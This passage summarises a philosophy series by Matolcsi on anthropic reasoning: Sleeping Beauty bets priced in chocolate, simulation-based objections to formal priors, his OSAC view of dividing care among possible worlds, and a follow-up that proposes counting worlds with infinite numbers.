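Matolcsi then replaces money with chocolate. At each awakening, Beauty can choose to get a piece if the coin landed heads, or if a random number generator, run afresh each time, gives a number below p. Her probability of heads is the p that makes her indifferent between the two. Choosing the coin gives her 1/2 a piece on average. If two identical pieces are twice as good as one, even though she forgets the first, choosing the generator is worth p/2 + 2p/2 = 3p/2 pieces, so p is 1/3.

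But Beauty might think that repeating an identical experience adds nothing. Then all that matters is the chance of having it at least once. Choosing the coin makes this chance 1/2. Choosing the generator makes it p after heads and 1 − (1 − p)² after tails, so she is indifferent when

p/2 + (1 − (1 − p)²)/2 = 1/2.

This simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0, which gives p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. If she thinks the second piece adds something, but less than the first, her probability lies between 1/3 and 0.382. Matolcsi's intuition falls in this range.

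It is odd for the probability of a coin toss to depend on how much someone values forgotten chocolate. One commenter wanted to keep probability separate from utility, and another objected that real people can't have exactly the same experience twice. These objections count against defining probability by bets on experiences, but not against Matolcsi's main recommendation, which is to ask what decision Beauty faces before assigning her a probability.

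### Simulations and formal priors

Matolcsi argues that simulations undermine every formal prior he can think of, so priors such as the universal distribution may not avoid this dependence on values. We seem to live in the millennium in which our species will either spread to other planets or die out. Minds like ours use a tiny share of the universe's energy, while an advanced civilisation could capture much of the rest. Even if there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that such a civilisation spends a billionth of its resources simulating minds that believe they live in such a millennium, Matolcsi holds that the simulated minds would vastly outnumber the real ones.

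A rough calculation supports this. The Earth catches about 5 × 10^(−10) of the sun's light, and human brains use the equivalent of about a millionth of that. A thousand years is about 10^(−7) of the sun's lifetime. Multiplying these fractions shows that human brains use about 5 × 10^(−23) of the sun's lifetime output in a thousand years. A billionth of a billionth is 10^(−18), so if simulated minds need as much energy as brains do, they outnumber real ones by about 20,000 to 1, even before we count stars without life.

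Short simulations of one person making one decision take little computing power, so they may be especially common. The chance that it will rain when you step outside would then depend largely on who might be simulating you and why. Simulators could exploit this by running simulations to influence anyone who reasons this way. Matolcsi therefore uses probabilities for everyday questions only on the assumption that we are not in a simulation.

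One commenter replied that a strange conclusion may be evidence against our intuitions rather than against the prior. That is fair, because the argument doesn't show that we aren't in a simulation. But the argument does mean that a formal prior can't explain what people ordinarily mean by a 10% chance of rain.

### Caring about many kinds of world

Matolcsi ends the series with his own version of the caring view, Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC). He rejects reality fluid and divides his care among many distributions over worlds and moments, with a limit on how much each can contribute. Only about 0.1% of his care initially goes to mathematically simple worlds. The rest goes to other worlds, such as the most dramatic or the best.

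He still acts mostly as if the world is simple, because his choices matter only where someone in his situation can have an effect. Simple worlds get 0.1% of his care. He guesses a weight of only 0.1% for the possibility that simple-looking worlds like ours are the best place to influence any other kind of world, then divides that by four. The other 99.9% of his care therefore contributes about 0.025%, compared with 0.1% from simple worlds, so it makes up a fifth of the total. He lowers this share to about 1%, mainly because he has little idea how to help those other worlds. He admits that he made up the numbers, but the 0.1% hardly affects the one-fifth result, because it appears on both sides of the comparison.

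This explains why someone who loves dramatic worlds shouldn't expect dragons in a world that has looked orderly so far. But it doesn't rule out worlds that look orderly until tomorrow, when every wish comes true, since they contain the same observations up to now. To ignore such worlds, Matolcsi still has to care less about worlds whose laws suddenly change.

OSAC avoids a strange consequence of UDASSA. Under UDASSA, a civilisation that built the largest obelisk in the universe would be easier to locate, so its moments would gain measure, and civilisations would have a reason to compete over obelisks. Matolcsi declines to care more about people who build such obelisks. But this freedom leaves his weights without an exact definition, so two people can follow OSAC and disagree about almost anything.

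*PSA* (2026), a follow-up by another author, finds caring measures unmotivated and proposes using no measure at all. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, it uses number systems in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. We could then add up the occurrences of each possible next experience and compare the totals. A commenter objected that counting worlds already fails for a biased quantum coin, which has two outcomes with unequal probabilities. The author answered that within one universe we can keep the weights from quantum mechanics. The author concedes that the totals probably depend on the order in which we add things up, and suggests that a universal Turing machine might supply the order, though we would then have to choose the machine.
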